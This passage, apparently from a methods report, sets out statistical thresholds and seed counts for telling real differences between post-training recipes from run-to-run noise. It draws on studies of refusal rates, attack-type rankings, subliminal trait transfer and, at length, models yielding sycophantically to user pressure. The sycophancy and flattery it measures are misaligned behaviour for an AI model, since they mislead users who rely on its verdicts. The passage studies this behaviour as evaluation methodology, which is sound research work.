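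All of this assumes that scores follow a normal distribution across runs, that both models answered the same prompts, and that the two recipes have equal spread. The last assumption often fails. In Liu and colleagues' political experiments on Qwen, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.023 for SFT–DPO and 0.064 for SFT–GRPO. With unequal spreads the threshold for two single runs is

1.96 × √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))

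which gives 0.133 here. A researcher who had repeated only the DPO path and assumed the same spread for both would have used 0.064, less than half the right value.

The threshold also assumes one comparison, chosen in advance. Someone who scores two models on 20 independent traits should expect a difference above 2.77σ on one trait by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the threshold for each trait has to rise to about 4.3σ.

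### A threshold for refusal scores

Fraser and colleagues reported harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 over five seeds. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.039. Two single runs would then have to differ by about 0.11 before we could attribute the difference to the recipe. If a team added a safety precaution and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.73, the drop would be too small to attribute to the precaution.

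The threshold of 0.11 is rough, because it is based on the widest range among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch. If all 20 had the same spread and were independent, the widest range would typically be about 4 standard deviations, which would make σ about 0.022 and the threshold 0.06. This correction is probably too strong, because the five epochs of a run are not independent. However, estimating σ from only five runs requires a multiplier of about 3.9 instead of 2.77, which raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.15.

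The scores may also include sampling noise, with a standard deviation of at most 0.020. Removing that much noise from the estimate of 0.039 leaves a standard deviation of √(0.039² − 0.020²), or about 0.033, due to the seed alone. A team that averaged many evaluations of each model would then use a threshold of about 0.09. A team that evaluates each model once should keep the estimate of 0.039, because its scores also contain sampling noise.

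I would not attribute a nine-point difference between two single runs of this recipe to anything the developer did. A 20-point difference would be convincing under any of these estimates.

### What more runs buy

Chang and colleagues calculated that a single model's average non-refusal rate, used as an estimate for its pretraining dataset, has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The datasets' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the chance error from using one model is about as large as the differences between datasets. Averaging over three base models with one post-training seed each reduces the standard error to 1.99 points. When they ranked pairs of datasets using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the averages of all six models per dataset in 23.4% of comparisons.

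The arithmetic of normal distributions predicts nearly the same figure. If the real averages have standard deviation s and each measurement has error σ, the chance that a comparison comes out backwards is

arctan(σ/s)/π

With σ = 3.44 and s = 3.5 this is 25%. Three base models per dataset would reduce it to about 16%.

These errors are too large for comparing two models from one base, because they include the variation between pretraining runs. The standard deviation of 3.44 points combines 2.7 from the base, 2.1 from the post-training seed and 0.15 from sampling, added as variances. Two models from one base share the first component, so their threshold is 2.77 × 2.1, or 5.8 points, compared with 9.5 for models from separate pretraining runs. If post-training recipes differed as much as these datasets do, a single pair of models from one base would still rank two recipes in the wrong order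 about 17% of the time.

The advantage of a shared base is larger for some questions. Chang and colleagues also tested whether the type of attack that works better on one model works better on another. When one type led by 10 to 20 points on the first model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model with the same base but a new post-training seed, and 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run on the same dataset.

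Runs that share a base also tell us more about the recipe on that base than about the recipe in general. For a claim about that base, averaging three post-training runs reduces the error due to the seed from 2.1 to 1.2 points. For a claim about the same recipe on any base pretrained on this data, the error is still √(2.7² + 1.2²), or about 3.0 points, because all three runs inherit whatever is unusual about their base. One run on each of three bases would reduce that error to 2.0 points.

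The developer has to know σ to use any of these thresholds, and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. From three runs of their Greek reasoning recipe, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With σ at 4.4, the threshold for comparing two single runs is 12 points, but across the interval it ranges from 6 to 77.

They also estimate how many seeds their own comparisons would need. For a real difference Δ, the number per recipe is

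n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 1.28 sets the power at 90%, so nine out of ten such experiments would detect a difference of that size. Their largest effect, 6.3 points, needs about 11 seeds per recipe. An effect of 3.2 points needs about 40, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. At 80% power, the two effects would need about 8 and 30 seeds per recipe.

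These numbers are uncertain because σ is uncertain. If σ is at the low end of its interval rather than 4.4, detecting the larger effect takes 3 seeds, and at the high end it takes about 400. A developer planning such an experiment would do better to train a few runs, re-estimate σ, and then decide how many more to train, adjusting the final test for that extra look at the data.

One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's accuracy effects did survive, that of a second training phase that adds examples without reasoning. The effect is 6.9 points, smaller than the 7.7 points between their best and worst seeds, but it was measured across 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gives it a p-value of 0.0008. If the models divide almost evenly between the two kinds of recipe and vary by 4.4 points, the threshold for a difference in averages is about 4.5 points. An effect smaller than the gap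 between two seeds can therefore be real if it is measured over enough runs.

### Behaviours that only some runs show

Two of the three Greek models had almost the same accuracy and the third was about eight points lower, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that runs occasionally fail, more than that they vary evenly. Three runs are too few to establish this, but if they are right, a normal distribution is the wrong model. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on reinforcement learning experiments, shows that a statistical test's estimated error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold.

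The problem is worst for behaviours that are either present or absent. Suppose that 20% of the runs of a recipe produce a model that flatters users in most conversations, and the other 80% produce models that never do. The chance that three runs all miss the behaviour is

0.8³ = 0.512

or about 51%. Five runs all miss it 33% of the time, and ten runs 11% of the time. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once has to train 14 models.

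The normal formula can set the threshold too low or too high here. If none of the three runs produces a flatterer, their scores are identical and the estimated σ is zero. Any flattery in a model from a second recipe then looks infinitely significant, even if both recipes produce flatterers 20% of the time. In that case, a researcher who trains three models with one recipe and one with the other would make this mistake in about 10% of attempts (0.512 × 0.2). If the researcher knows the true spread, which is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 for a trait scored 0 or 1, the threshold for two single runs is 1.11, and no difference can pass it because the largest possible difference is 1.

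Counting runs makes more sense. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports success rates with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from coin-toss probabilities. For zero affected runs out of three, the 95% interval extends from 0% to 71%, so three unaffected runs are only weak evidence that the behaviour is rare. For comparing two recipes, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would distribute the affected runs at least as unevenly as observed. If all three runs of one recipe show the behaviour and none of the other three do, the p-value is 0.10. The same complete split with four runs each gives 0.03, so even a complete split needs at least four runs per recipe to be significant at the 5% level.

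The cut-off for counting a run as affected should be fixed beforehand. If it falls in the middle of a continuous range of scores, runs that barely differ will land on opposite sides of it, as happened with some of Schreiber and Goldstein's "inconsistent" models. Plotting every run's score shows whether the cut-off separates similar runs, which a mean with an error bar would hide.

### The sycophancy comparison

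Huang and Cai's sycophancy study is a good test of these thresholds because it compares different post-trainings of the same base model. They don't report repeating any post-training route, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that the intervals cover variation over test items, "not over independent training runs".

One of their measures is how much more often a model abandons its initial verdict when the user states the opposite opinion than when the user makes a neutral remark. They calculate it from the model's probabilities for the two verdicts, so it has almost no sampling noise. The table shows their results for 240 factual claims, in percentage points. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the largest standard deviation between runs at which the gap would still be surprising. For the two Llama bases, each with three models, the threshold is 3.31σ, because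 the largest of three gaps tends to be wider by chance than a single gap.

| Base model | Extra abandonment under pressure | Largest gap | σ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Instruct 50, Think 68 | 18 | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Instruct 29, Think 33 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Tülu 12, Meta 22, Hermes 25 | 13 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Tülu 13, Meta 9, Hermes 16 | 7 | 2.1 |

Nobody has published σ for this measure. If σ were close to the 2.1 points for refusals in Chang and colleagues' models, the 18-point and 13-point gaps would pass easily and the 7-point gap would be borderline. If σ were 3.9 points, the value from Fraser and colleagues' widest range, only the 18-point gap would clearly pass. The 4-point gap would fail with either value. Both values come from other recipes, and the spread for sycophancy could well be larger.

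The conversation format also affects the scores. The table uses plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. With each model's own chat format, the gap between the two OLMo-3 7B models shrinks from 18 points to 7, and the order of the two 32B models reverses. I would therefore not rank any of these recipes by sycophancy on this evidence, except perhaps to say that the Think version of OLMo-3 7B gives in more than the Instruct version with plain labels.

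On the moral scenarios, Huang and Cai find that the amount of yielding changes by a median of 11 points from base to final model, increasing in some cases and decreasing in others. Every repeat would start from the same base model, so only the final model varies by chance and the threshold is 1.96σ. A change of 11 points exceeds this threshold if σ is below 5.6. Different recipes would produce changes in both directions, but so would chance.

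Huang and Cai's main finding concerns which items a model yields on, where the differences are far larger. Six of the final models have a public checkpoint from their own DPO stage. Across both sets of questions and both conversation formats, using that checkpoint to predict which items the final model yields on removed between 76% and 98% of the error left after accounting for the model's answers without pressure. The best other model from the same base never removed more than 34%. The ranges don't overlap in any of the 24 comparisons, so a lucky pair of models can't explain the result.

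This consistency doesn't show whether the recipe or chance determines the pattern, because only the DPO checkpoint comes from the same run as the final model. If chance in post-training reshuffled the items each time, all 24 comparisons would look the same as they do now, and adding more models with the same design wouldn't help. A second run of the same recipe would show that the recipe determines the pattern if it removed about 90% of the error, or that chance does if it removed about 20%.

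The study's closest thing to a repeat is a group of five OLMo-3 7B models, each trained from the base on different data with reinforcement learning alone. The mathematics and code models predict each other well, removing about 90% of the error under plain labels. They differ in both data and run, so neither difference can have changed the pattern much. But the untrained base also removes 91% to 94% of the error for these two models, which suggests that reinforcement learning barely altered which items they yield on. We can therefore learn little from their agreement about longer training that includes supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

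Some of the paper's conclusions don't need repeated runs. In 29 lineages, apart from the models trained with reinforcement learning alone, the base predicted little of the final pattern (a median of 3% and at most 31% of the error). So the pattern mostly forms during post-training, whether because of the recipe or chance. The advice to auditors doesn't need repeated runs either. For Tülu-3 70B, a list of vulnerable items from its own DPO checkpoint matched the final model's list with 90% precision, compared with 50% for a list from another model with the same base. The checkpoint's list helps an auditor find that model's weak points even if a second run would have different ones.

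The paper's most vivid example illustrates the finding well but adds no evidence for it. In the example, someone puts peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. The user's opposing opinion raises the chance that Hermes-3 abandons its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raises it only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. Huang and Cai chose this item because it showed the largest difference among items where one model was very sensitive to pressure and the other was not. To be distinguishable from variation between runs, the largest of 240 differences would have to exceed about 5.2σ for that item, where σ is the spread of a single item's score between runs.

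### When repeating a run costs too much

Developers of frontier models can fairly object that nobody will train a model ten times to check whether it is slightly more agreeable than the last one. Post-training alone is expensive for a very large model, especially with long reinforcement learning, and outsiders usually lack the data to repeat it.

Some of the repeat runs may already exist. A team that follows Lambert's advice to train several seeds and keep the best could run its character tests on the discarded models without any further training. It should also include the released model and explain how it chose that one.

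A team can also reduce compute by repeating only the last stage, for example by starting several DPO runs from one saved SFT model and measuring the spread. This leaves out variation from earlier stages, so on average it underestimates the total spread. If a claimed difference is below the threshold calculated from the last stage alone, it is almost certainly below the full threshold too. A difference above the last-stage threshold could still be below the full one. Even the last-stage threshold can be large. In Chang and colleagues' three DPO runs on OLMo 2 1B, refusals of harmless requests had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the threshold for comparing two single runs would be 11 points. That estimate is based on only three runs and excludes any variation from SFT.

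Full repeats are practical with smaller models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The study trains five students per condition on the same data, with different LoRA starting values and data orders, and calculates t-based intervals across them. It ran about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed on consumer graphics cards in roughly 518 GPU-hours, an average of less than half a GPU-hour each, including data generation and testing.

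A spread measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Chang and colleagues found similar agreement between seeds from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment the largest gap between seeds was in DeepSeek-V3.1, the biggest model they tested. Erratic results on a small model are a good reason to distrust a single large run, but steady results are weaker evidence that a large run can be trusted. Fine-tuning the large model twice would at least show whether the small model's σ is badly wrong for it.

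A developer who can train each model only once can still compare several independent pairs of models. For example, a team testing whether a new preference dataset makes assistants warmer could train two copies of each of six different base models, one on the old dataset and one on the new. Each pair gives one difference, and the scatter of the six differences already includes chance in training, so the team doesn't have to estimate σ separately. The permutation test in *Probe with Participation Trophies* suits this design. It adds up the differences, recalculates the total for every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many totals are at least as far from zero as the original.

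Six pairs have 64 possible combinations of signs. If all six differences favor the new dataset, only two combinations are as extreme, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. The test assumes that without a real effect, a difference of any given size would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Equal averages don't guarantee this, so the result can still be misleading if a recipe fails badly in a few runs.

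The pairs also have to be independent. If all six models were trained on one generated dataset that happened to be unusual, they would share its quirks, and the test would count the same chance effect six times. The study of subliminal learning has this limit, because its five seeds per trait share a fixed dataset. Its claims depend instead on whether the effect appears broadly across traits, tasks and models, with each trait counted as one replication.

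Researchers usually want to know the recipe's average effect, and they can estimate it from independent pairs of models. Those pairs don't show why two particular released models differ.
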